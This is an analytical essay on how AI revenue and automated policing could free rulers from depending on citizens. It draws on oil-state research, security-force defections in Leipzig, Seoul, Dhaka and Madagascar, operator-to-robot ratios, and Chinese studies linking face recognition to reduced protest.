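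The effect of oil wealth on a country's government seems to depend on how democratic the country already was. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not. Whoever held power when the money arrived could use it to stay in power. Earlier democracy is no guarantee, however. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958 and nationalised its oil in 1976, but by the late 2010s it was a dictatorship. If AI income works the same way, it would tend to entrench one-party rule in China while leaving American democracy a better chance of surviving.

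Alaska partly resembles a government that funds itself without taxing work. It abolished its state income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend gives them a reason to watch the fund. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on running the state. But in 2016, after the oil price collapsed, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. The next governor won office promising full payments, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required.

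Alaskan voters could therefore make cuts unpopular but not prevent them. They also have protections that citizens of an independent oil state would lack. They can move to another state without a visa, and the federal government taxes their wages and enforces their right to vote.

Oil money sometimes reaches citizens without elections. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970. This supports the idea that people can win a share of wealth they did not produce, but automated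 enforcement could remove the kind of threat that gave the sultan a reason to share.

### Does paying tax make people demand more?

A premise of rentier-state theory is that people demand more from a government that taxes them. In a study published in 2013, Laura Paler tested this with 1,863 people in Blora, a district on Java, Indonesia. She led some to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and take political action against the local government.

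In a 2020 study, Jonathan Weigel examined a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. Most residents had never before received a formal tax demand. The share of owners who paid property tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation also rose by about five percentage points, or 31%, as more residents attended town meetings or submitted evaluations of the government. To take part, the average resident gave up the equivalent of a day's household income.

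The campaign also led residents to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to corruption and had a greater duty to provide services. Some may have demanded more because they had learned that money was available. A government with large revenues from AI might face similar demands without taxing anyone's wages.

Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues, however, ran six other experiments in Ghana and Uganda and reported in 2020 that people were about as willing to hold officials to account for oil revenue or foreign aid as for taxes. In Ross's data, the link between taxes and democracy faded two or three years after a change in taxation.

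Taxation probably makes some people more demanding, at least for a while, but the experiments measured only citizens' demands and not how governments responded to them.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

An economy that ran on AI would differ from an oil economy in several ways, some of them reassuring.

| | Oil state | State that lives on AI income | Outlook for citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
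| Staff | Needs human soldiers, officials and technicians | Could replace most of them | Worse |
| Other jobs | People can work outside the oil industry | People may find little work that pays | Worse |
| Duration | Wells run dry and prices crash | Income could keep growing | Worse |
| Reach | Affects some countries, while others still need their workers | Could affect nearly every country at once | Worse |
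| Voters | Many oil states had no free elections when the money came | Voters in several leading AI countries can tax it | Better |
| Customers | Foreigners buy most of the oil | Many customers are local people and firms | Better at first |
| Mobility | The oil field cannot move | Companies can build elsewhere | Mixed |

If Andersen and colleagues are right, countries partly recover from the political effects of oil as it runs down. A government's income from AI would not run down in this way, which makes the outlook worse. Pressure from abroad would also weaken if other governments had lost the same reasons to listen to their people.

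Voters are the best reason for hope, especially if change is slow. While most revenue still comes from wages, a parliament could tax AI companies and prevent any single leader from controlling the money. In a fast transition, the companies might become the government's main source of income before parliament had settled the rules. Evidence from oil revenue suggests that it matters who controls the government when the new money arrives.

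People might have leverage for a time as local customers. If households lose their wages, companies that sell to them lose revenue, and so do governments that tax sales. Drago and Laine reply that governments, companies and rich people could eventually trade mostly with one another in energy, computing power and robots. Ordinary people could keep their influence as customers only if somebody gave them money to spend, and they would again be relying on a promise.

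The effect of companies that can move abroad is harder to judge. A dictator could not easily seize their profits if they might move their models and build new data centres elsewhere. He might then have to keep taxing ordinary people's land and purchases, which would give him some reason to listen to them. Andersen and Ross's findings are consistent with this, since oil did not seem to protect dictators while private companies held most of the profits. But if a government drew most of its revenue from four companies, their threat to leave would worry it far more than a protest by people who paid nothing. Even under an elected government, citizens would lose leverage to shareholders.

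The need for staff may be the most important difference. In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a general strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Production collapsed for weeks. Chávez kept power, partly because the army stayed loyal, but he fired about 18,000 of the company's employees, and it lost much of its expertise. With machines to run the wells, he could have ignored the strike.

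According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), researchers increasingly agree that oil-rich autocrats often struggle with violent challenges but seem to suppress nonviolent pressure easily. People who cannot win concessions from such a ruler by striking or withholding taxes may still be able to take up arms, and the ruler needs human soldiers to stop them.

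## What changes if machines replace soldiers and police?

A ruler who no longer needs people's work or taxes can ignore a strike, but he still has to stop a crowd that marches on his palace. So far this has taken thousands of armed people, any of whom might decide not to help. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The government had several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen waiting, but nobody gave the order to shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

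### Why refusals spread

Breaking up a large protest by force takes commanders to pass on the order, drivers to bring the troops, officers ready to fire and guards to hold the people arrested. Any of them can refuse openly or do the job badly. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) therefore counts soldiers who ignore orders as defectors, even if they never join the protest.

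Some soldiers and police refuse orders for personal reasons. In 2000, Serbians from all over the country gathered in Belgrade to force out President Slobodan Milošević, and police officers ignored an order to fire on them. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd, according to the political scientist Erica Chenoweth in a Harvard Magazine profile, *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Chenoweth adds that the officers realised their long-term interests lay with the protesters.

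Self-interest can make refusals spread. Suppose an officer expects ten years in prison if he refuses to shoot and the government survives, twenty years if he shoots and it falls, and none otherwise. If he cares only about minimising his expected time in prison, he should refuse once he thinks the government has more than a one-in-three chance of falling. Every colleague who refuses raises that chance, so a few refusals can soon become hundreds. Robots would not fear prison, and their behaviour would not depend on who seemed to be winning.

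Rulers have long looked for soldiers who will not refuse orders. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him and brought in units from other regions, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Foreign soldiers are even less likely to have relatives among the protesters. Saudi Arabia sent troops to support Bahrain's monarchy during the uprising of 2011, which failed even though more than 3.5% of the population took part. In Chenoweth's earlier data, movements with that much participation had almost always succeeded.

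Rulers also fear that their soldiers will overthrow them, and many guard against this by splitting their forces into rival units. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where rulers had taken many precautions against coups. This may explain why governments that look very stable sometimes collapse within weeks. Personal loyalists seem to serve dictators better, but they are limited in number. Obedient machines would let a ruler build a large force without fearing that it might plot against him.

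### What the record of uprisings shows

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on defection. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The true rate for nonviolent campaigns is probably lower, because movements that the police crushed at the start rarely entered the records. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the main limitation of their study.

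They also recorded whether each government's security forces had defected on a large scale. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, they report that defections made success 46 times more likely. This figure refers to the odds of full success against failure. The chance of success could not have been 46 times higher, since about half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. If a campaign would otherwise have a 10% chance of success (odds of one to nine), defections would raise that chance to about 84%, leaving partial successes aside. With so few campaigns, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

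The data do not record whether the defections came before the government began to lose. Some soldiers may have changed sides because they could see that the government would fall, in which case the campaign's success partly caused their defection. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their design cannot establish causes.

Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without defections. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials changed sides while the security forces did not. In South Africa, strikes and boycotts led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. A government with robot police could still lose this way if it needed the businesses and officials who turned against it.

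Stephan and Chenoweth found no statistically significant difference between nonviolent and violent campaigns in how often they led to defections. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue in *Disaggregating Defection* that earlier studies lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. They found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns. Unarmed protesters may therefore depend more on soldiers who do nothing than on soldiers who join them, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove that inaction.

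Campaigns have become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the record to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010, when violent ones succeeded 8% of the time. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010.

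In 2020, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average participation at a campaign's peak had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Organisers relied too heavily on marches and too little on strikes, and more than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth was giving more weight to a decline in defections. Governments had learned to purge doubtful officers and train the rest to resist appeals from the crowd. More killing does not seem to be the reason, since Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's finding that 23% of nonviolent campaigns from 1955 to 2013 suffered mass killings and that this share had been falling.

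Rulers have made their human forces more reliable without robots. If they continue to succeed, replacing those forces with machines will reduce protesters' leverage less than the record of the 1990s would suggest, because protesters will already have lost much of it.

### Seoul, Dhaka and Antananarivo

Three recent crises show what soldiers can still do by refusing orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed of himself (Tokson 2025, *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*). Within about three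 hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had got past the soldiers and police and voted to end martial law.

Yoon also lacked support among politicians. Leaders of his own party repudiated the decision to send troops (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but several senior commanders did what he wanted. In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his former defence minister to 30 years (Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). The court also convicted the heads of the national and Seoul police. In July, a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon became final while he was appealing the life sentence (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

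South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed President Yoon in April 2025, said parliament had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. If machines had been sent in their place, Yoon would have needed the cooperation of only the men at the top, who were willing.

Human police and soldiers will also shoot protesters, and in Bangladesh the army refused to do so only after weeks of killing. Students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota system for government jobs, and police and other security forces shot at them. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have been killed between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. On the night of 4 August, according to Reuters, the army's generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce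 a curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India the next day.

*Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, places Madagascar in a wave of youth protests that reached several continents in 2025. The protests there began in September over water and power cuts. On 11 October, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the crowds in the capital, Antananarivo. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and parliament impeached him on 14 October. A CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was taking power and became president three days later. The same unit had helped Rajoelina seize power in 2009.

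Soldiers who refuse to shoot people do not always hand power to them. When a government depends on soldiers, some of the resulting leverage belongs to the soldiers, who can use it for themselves. Replacing them with machines could therefore protect an elected government from its own army, as long as nobody else took control of the machines.

### Whom a leader has to reward

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain how leaders stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of that group whose support the leader needs. As in Lizzeri and Persico's account of why the vote spread, a leader can buy support with private rewards, such as cash and government jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone. A leader with $100 million to spend could give 1,000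 generals and officials $100,000 each, but a million voters would get only $100 each and might prefer a better water supply. Leaders who need fewer supporters therefore tend to spend more on private rewards.

In 2016, the researcher Heather Roff applied this theory to autonomous weapons on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Most of the debate about such weapons concerned war, but Roff thought authoritarian governments would also want to use them at home. A ruler must satisfy the people who commit violence for him, because they may want more money or change their minds. If machines did this work, he could reward fewer people. He might even frighten the remaining members of his coalition into supporting him.

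Roff considers the objection that no leader can rule without a large bureaucracy. She replies that every past system of oppression also relied on people to carry out the violence, so there is no historical example of what might happen without them. This is fair, but it also means nobody has shown that such a system would work. A leader who terrified his tax collectors and engineers would still need them to do their jobs. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff thinks a ruler with plentiful resources or foreign aid might survive anyway, and that others would copy him.

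The people a leader still needed could also become more powerful. According to selectorate theory, a leader can keep supporters loyal with smaller rewards when they are easy to replace. A ruler can find another palace guard among thousands of applicants, but he may have only a few engineers who understand the system that controls his robots. Those engineers could demand large payments or lock him out of the system.

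Tokson, a law professor, names four ways in which automated enforcement would help an autocrat. Most directly, a commander would need to enlist fewer people. In the extreme case, one person could dominate an area without any human allies, and Tokson warns that a local official could do this in a small jurisdiction, as a ruler could in a whole country. Machines would also carry out orders that people might hesitate or be ashamed to follow. They cost less than a police force large enough to watch the same area. And fully automated systems have no employees who might expose abuses.

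The loss of whistleblowers could matter a great deal. A Syrian military photographer known as Caesar smuggled out tens of thousands of photographs from 2011 to 2013, many of them of people who had died in the government's prisons. If a machine had taken the photographs, there would have been no photographer to smuggle them out. But automated systems store records, which outsiders can steal. The Xinjiang Police Files, a large collection of photographs and documents about China's detention of Uyghurs, came from a hacker who broke into police computers.

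Robots might also make repression look milder. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against unarmed people often backfires, because it angers the public and makes officials doubt the government. A reader commenting on Roff's post points out that police robots could use more nonlethal force, since a machine does not need to shoot in self-defence. A crackdown without deaths would give protesters fewer martyrs. But people might be especially outraged that a government had sent robots against them, and there is too little experience so far to know which reaction to expect.

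### Two hundred operators

A ruler could gain these advantages without fully autonomous machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 10,000 police officers and 5% of them would obey any order. Those 500 could not police the city by themselves. But if the ruler replaced the force with 10,000 machines and each operator ran 50 of them, he would need only 200 operators, all of whom could come from the 500.

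The effect of replacing soldiers and police with machines depends on how many machines one person can run and how long a crackdown lasts. Covering a post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week.

| Machines per operator | Posts to fill at one time | Staff for permanent cover | What 500 loyalists could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 42,000 | Neither a short crackdown nor permanent cover |
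| 10 | 1,000 | 4,200 | Neither |
| 20 | 500 | 2,100 | A single shift |
| 50 | 200 | 840 | A crackdown of several days, on long shifts |
| 100 | 100 | 420 | Permanent cover |

With 50 machines each, the loyalists could clear the streets for several days but could not patrol the city all year without help. They might not need to, since the other operators could handle ordinary work such as traffic accidents and burglaries. The ruler would need the loyalists only for orders that the others might refuse.

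He would also have to identify the 500 loyalists among his 10,000 officers. Suppose he uses a loyalty test that is right 90% of the time. It would pass 450 of the loyalists but also 950 of the other 9,500 officers. If he picked 200 operators from those who passed, only about 64 of them would obey any order. A second, equally accurate and independent test would raise that to about 162. Most officers have never faced an order to fire on a crowd, so 90% accuracy may be optimistic.

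The control room would make up for some of his mistakes. According to the comment under Roff's post, digital records would make operators easier to supervise, and a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators in one building. If an operator refused an order, a supervisor could transfer her 50 machines to someone else within seconds, whereas a soldier who refuses in the street keeps his rifle, and his comrades can see what he has done. But 200 operators in one building can talk to each other, and protesters would know where to find them.

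The operators would be cheap to reward. Annual loyalty bonuses of $10,000 for each of the 10,000 officers would have cost the ruler $100 million a year. He could pay each of the 200 operators ten times as much for a total of $20 million.

### How many people stand behind each machine?

Armies so far have needed far more than one person for every 50 machines. The figures below count different kinds of staff, so they allow only a rough comparison.

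| System | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| American Predator drone, 2011 | About 168 | 1 in the air for 24 hours |
| Ukrainian attack drones | 2 to 4 in a typical crew | Usually 1 in the air at a time |
| Ukrainian drones linked by software, 2025 | 3 | Usually 3, sometimes 8 |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023: remote assistants | 1 | 15 to 20 |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023: all operations staff | 3 | 2 |

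The Predator figure comes from the US Air Force and includes mechanics and analysts who watched the video. Ukrainian crews are much smaller because their drones are simpler and most fly only once. A crew typically includes a pilot, someone who prepares the explosives and sometimes a second pilot who watches from another drone. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of these drones failed to reach their targets.

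Software is reducing the number of people needed to operate machines, but it can leave a large support staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit used three people for an attack with linked drones that would otherwise have taken nine. After a person approved the target, the drones' software coordinated the timing of the strike. In civilian use, the robotaxi company Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. But the New York Times reported that Cruise had about one and a half operations workers per vehicle, many of whom never directed a car.

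Machines could be easier to use in a city than on a battlefield, because the government controls the electricity and the mobile network, and protesters rarely have missiles or powerful jammers. But pulling people out of a crowd, carrying them downstairs and locking them up without killing them is much harder for a robot than exploding is for a drone. We can therefore learn little from Ukraine about how many people that work would take.

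Support staff would also have less power to stop a crackdown than soldiers do. If mechanics refused to work, most of the robots would keep running until they broke down or needed parts. If the people who charged or fuelled them refused, the robots might last a day. A mechanics' strike would have been too slow to affect Yoon's attempt to shut down parliament, which failed within hours. Many support staff would also not know what the machines were about to do, so they could not refuse in advance. Support staff could do more against a long occupation or a ruler who needed his machines every day.

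Other dependencies would give outsiders leverage. On 24 July 2025, the satellite network Starlink failed for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had gone down along the entire front. A small dictatorship that bought its robots abroad would depend on the seller for software and spare parts. The seller's government could then extract concessions, as a country that lends troops can today, but would have no particular reason to use this power on behalf of the protesters.

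Hacking might restore some power to citizens. In January 2022, a group of Belarusian hackers said they had encrypted computers belonging to the state railway to slow the movement of Russian troops. A similar attack on a control system might stop thousands of police robots at once, whereas appeals to individual officers could not stop that many together. But it would take rare skills, and a ruler or a rival general could use the same method to take over the machines.

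### Could machines refuse?

People often obey terrible orders, as the police in Bangladesh did, so machines with the right rules might behave better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from firing if the shot broke the rules. A police robot could have a rule against firing on unarmed people or blocking lawmakers from entering parliament. It would not panic, seek revenge or fear a court martial, and it could record every order it received.

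Deciding whether an order is lawful is harder. South Korea's president can declare martial law in some emergencies. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had misused this power, and the criminal court took more than a year to rule that his actions were an insurrection. Soldiers at the doors had to decide within minutes, and so would a robot. Narrow rules, such as the one about parliament, would avoid some of this difficulty because they would apply even in a real emergency.

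Identical machines would also all obey an order or all refuse it. Suppose each of 10,000 soldiers has a 30% chance of refusing an order and decides independently. About 3,000 will refuse, and almost certainly no fewer than 2,800. If 10,000 identical robots run software with a 30% chance of blocking the order, there is a 30% chance that all of them refuse and a 70% chance that none do. Real soldiers influence each other, so their choices are not fully independent, but they still have different families and consciences.

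Software could be more reliable than human conscience if it is well made, and much less reliable if it is not. The harder problem is that someone must be able to change it, because engineers need to correct faults and a parliament may want to revise the rules. If the ruler controls the updates, he can remove the rule against firing on unarmed people just before ordering the robots to do it. Purging and retraining 10,000 officers takes years, and the officers and their families notice. An update could reach 10,000 robots in one night, and only the few people who had to approve and install it would have a chance to refuse.

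## How much enforcement is automated already, and what has it done to protest?

As of late 2026, machines do much of governments' surveillance and make a growing share of the decisions about whom the police should investigate, but people still make nearly all the arrests and fire nearly all the shots. No police force yet has 10,000 armed robots whose software a ruler could update overnight, so a ruler who faces a large crowd still depends on human police and soldiers. But cameras and databases can help the police prevent the crowd from gathering, so that he doesn't have to rely on them to confront it.

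| System | Where police use it | What people still do | What rests mainly on claims by sellers or officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition | China, Dubai, London, many American cities | Check the match and stop the person | That it can find anyone within minutes |
| Combined government data | China, American immigration enforcement | Investigate the names and make arrests | That it can predict who will cause trouble |
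| Drones sent to emergency calls | United States, Dubai | Supervise the flight and deal with whoever is there | That the drones reduce crime |
| Patrol robots | China, United States, Dubai | Answer the robot's alerts and make arrests | That a robot can catch a suspect by itself |

### Cameras that recognise faces

Face recognition software converts a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces on a list. If two sets of numbers are close enough, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Some police forces scan crowds live, while others, including most American ones, mainly use the software afterwards to identify a suspect from a photograph.

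Tokson cites estimates that China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, and the authorities there have put face recognition even in hotels and karaoke bars. Chicago and New York have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras. Dubai's police said AI cameras helped them arrest 319 suspects in 2018. In Britain, South Wales Police used live face recognition at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018. Police first used it at a London protest, an anti-immigration demonstration, on 16 May 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the technology.

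Early uses of live facial recognition led to few arrests. South Wales Police scanned over 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest, as Zalnieriute reports in *Power and Protest*. London's Metropolitan Police credited the software with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces. An error rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 3,000 false alerts.

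Those are the police's own figures, for clear live images and a short watchlist. Searching a huge database for the face in a blurred photograph is much less reliable. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States up to March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. In these cases, a person had checked the software's suggestion and accepted it.

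Officials in China make much larger claims. Zalnieriute repeats one, that a national camera programme called Sharp Eyes can locate someone in less than seven minutes. In 2017, a BBC reporter gave the police in Guiyang his photograph and they found him in seven minutes, but they were expecting him. ChinaFile, a magazine that studied Chinese purchasing records, warned that outsiders too often mistake official rhetoric for results, and said that China had not built a system able to track anyone at any time.

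### Software that picks suspects

Some governments also use software to decide whom to investigate. In Xinjiang, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and officials' visits to people's homes. According to leaked documents that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 as criminals. Officials still had to find, question and lock up these people themselves.

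Newer systems take in more kinds of data. The German broadcaster DW describes a Chinese system that logs how much petrol people use, where they usually shop and whether they often visit "petition areas", where citizens bring complaints against officials.

The United States has begun to combine data in similar ways. David Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* lists several examples. Immigration agents scan faces in the street with a phone app. Another app, made by the data company Palantir, uses the records of 79 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to help agents choose where to raid. Their agency has also bought a tool for drawing a circle around a protest on a map and following the phones that were there. The location data comes from advertisements inside apps, so the agency does not need the warrant that a phone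 company would demand.

An agent still decides whether to detain someone, but may rely on the face-scanning app instead of independent judgment. According to Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, immigration officials said that agents could treat a match in the app as definitive and ignore evidence of citizenship such as a birth certificate.

### Drones, patrol robots and one bomb

In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls. A drone takes off from a rooftop, often arrives before the patrol car, and sends video to a pilot and to the officers on their way. By its own count, the department avoided sending a patrol car after roughly one flight in five. Hundreds of American departments have started similar programs since 2025, when the aviation regulator made approval much faster. These drones save officers' time but cannot make arrests.

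Police can also use drones to watch protests. A Predator surveillance drone flew over Black Lives Matter protests in Minneapolis in 2020, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In June 2025, drones and helicopters filmed protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. EFF's Matthew Guariglia, quoted in Biometric Update, worried that the authorities were using the footage to build lists of attendees. This was possible, but he did not claim to know it had happened.

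Patrol robots are much less impressive than drones. Tokson describes one that New York's police tried in the Times Square subway station. It was a cone about five feet tall that weighed 400 pounds and carried 16 microphones. It patrolled for a few months from September 2023 with a human officer beside it, and the police then retired it. In Huntington Park, California, a woman saw a fight in 2019 and pressed the emergency button on a similar robot. The button wasn't connected to the police, and the robot played a recorded request to step out of the way and rolled on.

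Chinese patrol robots follow a wanted person until human officers arrive, according to Tokson. Some can also knock a suspect over or fire a net. The manufacturer Logon Technology says its ball-shaped model can reach 35 kilometres an hour, but much of the evidence is promotional video in which officers walk beside it. Dubai put a humanoid robot on duty in 2017, and a senior officer predicted that robots would make up a quarter of its police by 2030. The robot was far from able to do an officer's job, though visitors could report a crime on its touchscreen.

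American police have used a robot to kill someone at least once, though people made every decision. In Dallas in July 2016, a gunman who had killed five officers was hiding in a building. After hours of failed negotiation, police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives close to him, then detonated them.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill people in extreme cases. None of the city's robots carried a gun, but the police said they might equip one with explosives. After protests and national publicity, the board reversed itself a week later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) mainly fears that police would come to use armed robots for ordinary work. It points out that police acquired phone-tracking devices to fight terrorism and later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

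### How one arrest can stop a crowd

Surveillance can stop a protest without robots because most people will join only if enough others do. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. People who hated their government had pretended to support it, so nobody could tell how many others felt the same.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar process in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Suppose ten people in a village are angry about a corrupt mayor, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes to the square alone. The person with threshold 1 sees her and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and soon all ten are there.

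Now suppose the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before. The first protester stands in the square alone, because everyone else is waiting to see at least two people protesting.

| What the police do | People who protest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Detain the person with threshold 9 | 9 |
| Detain the person with threshold 5 | 5 |
| Detain the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Detain nobody, but frighten everyone into waiting for one more person | 0 |

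Detaining someone prevents far more protest if that person would have joined early, so police benefit from information about individuals. They can use camera footage of faces at a small protest in March to decide whom to visit before a larger one in June. Surveillance can also reduce protest without any arrests, as in the bottom row, if people think joining has become riskier.

But widespread anger makes a protest harder to stop. Suppose instead that two people have each threshold from 0 to 4. The police would then have to detain both of the people willing to go first. If they detained any other pair, the remaining eight people would all still protest.

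Technology also helps protesters, who can use their phones to find out how many others are ready to join. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) modelled both effects mathematically for a government that tries to repress its opponents before they mobilise. They concluded that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control overall, even though it also helps opponents organise.

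### What face recognition did to unrest in China

The effect of automated enforcement on protest is hard to test, because police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could show that places with face recognition have more protests, even if the software prevents many of them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather to avoid this problem.

Beraja and colleagues combined about three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. Police bought more face recognition after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. To measure the software's effect, the researchers used 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and visibility, to predict when unrest was likely in each prefecture, an area roughly the size of a city and its surroundings. They also took into account whether there was unrest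 elsewhere in China that day. They then compared how weather that favoured unrest affected places that had already bought a lot of face recognition and places that had bought little.

Such weather led to less unrest where the police had bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in past purchases cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by non-police institutions such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect richer or better-run local governments.

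The basic estimate is borderline statistically significant, though it becomes firmer when Beraja and colleagues account for population. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. The measure of purchases is imprecise because some of the face-recognition companies that won the contracts also sell ordinary hardware. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

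Their data also show that a year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones had desk jobs. This shift is small and far from replacing the police, but it is in the direction that the argument about automated enforcement predicts.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a larger study from August 2026, reached similar conclusions. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from Chinese cities and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras and possibly a little more common 200 to 400 metres away. People seem to avoid cameras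 by protesting nearby instead, but this does not help them if the police already know who they are.

The citywide result is a correlation, so other differences between the cities could partly explain it. Still, the two studies measured protest in different ways, and both found that cameras do little to reduce it across a city unless software can identify people by their faces.

### More detentions and less welfare

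If surveillance works by helping police find the right people, arrests should rise as it spreads. Xu Xu tested this in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), using the Golden Shield, an older Chinese system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted person bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

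About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Counties in the early group then raised their spending on police and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than the others did, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in waves that ended in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Political detentions nearly doubled there compared with other counties. The increase was roughly one extra known detention a year for every ten counties, so the police were targeting individuals rather than making mass arrests.

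Xu also found that surveillance affected people who never protested. A government that cannot tell its determined opponents from people who are merely unhappy has a reason to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify and detain the most determined opponents, it can spend less on everyone else. In the early Golden Shield counties, welfare spending still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere. Annual spending ended up about 31 million yuan lower than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 60 yuan per resident of an average county. Oman's sultan built a welfare state partly because he feared a revolt. Xu's results suggest that better surveillance can weaken this motive well before machines replace any soldiers.

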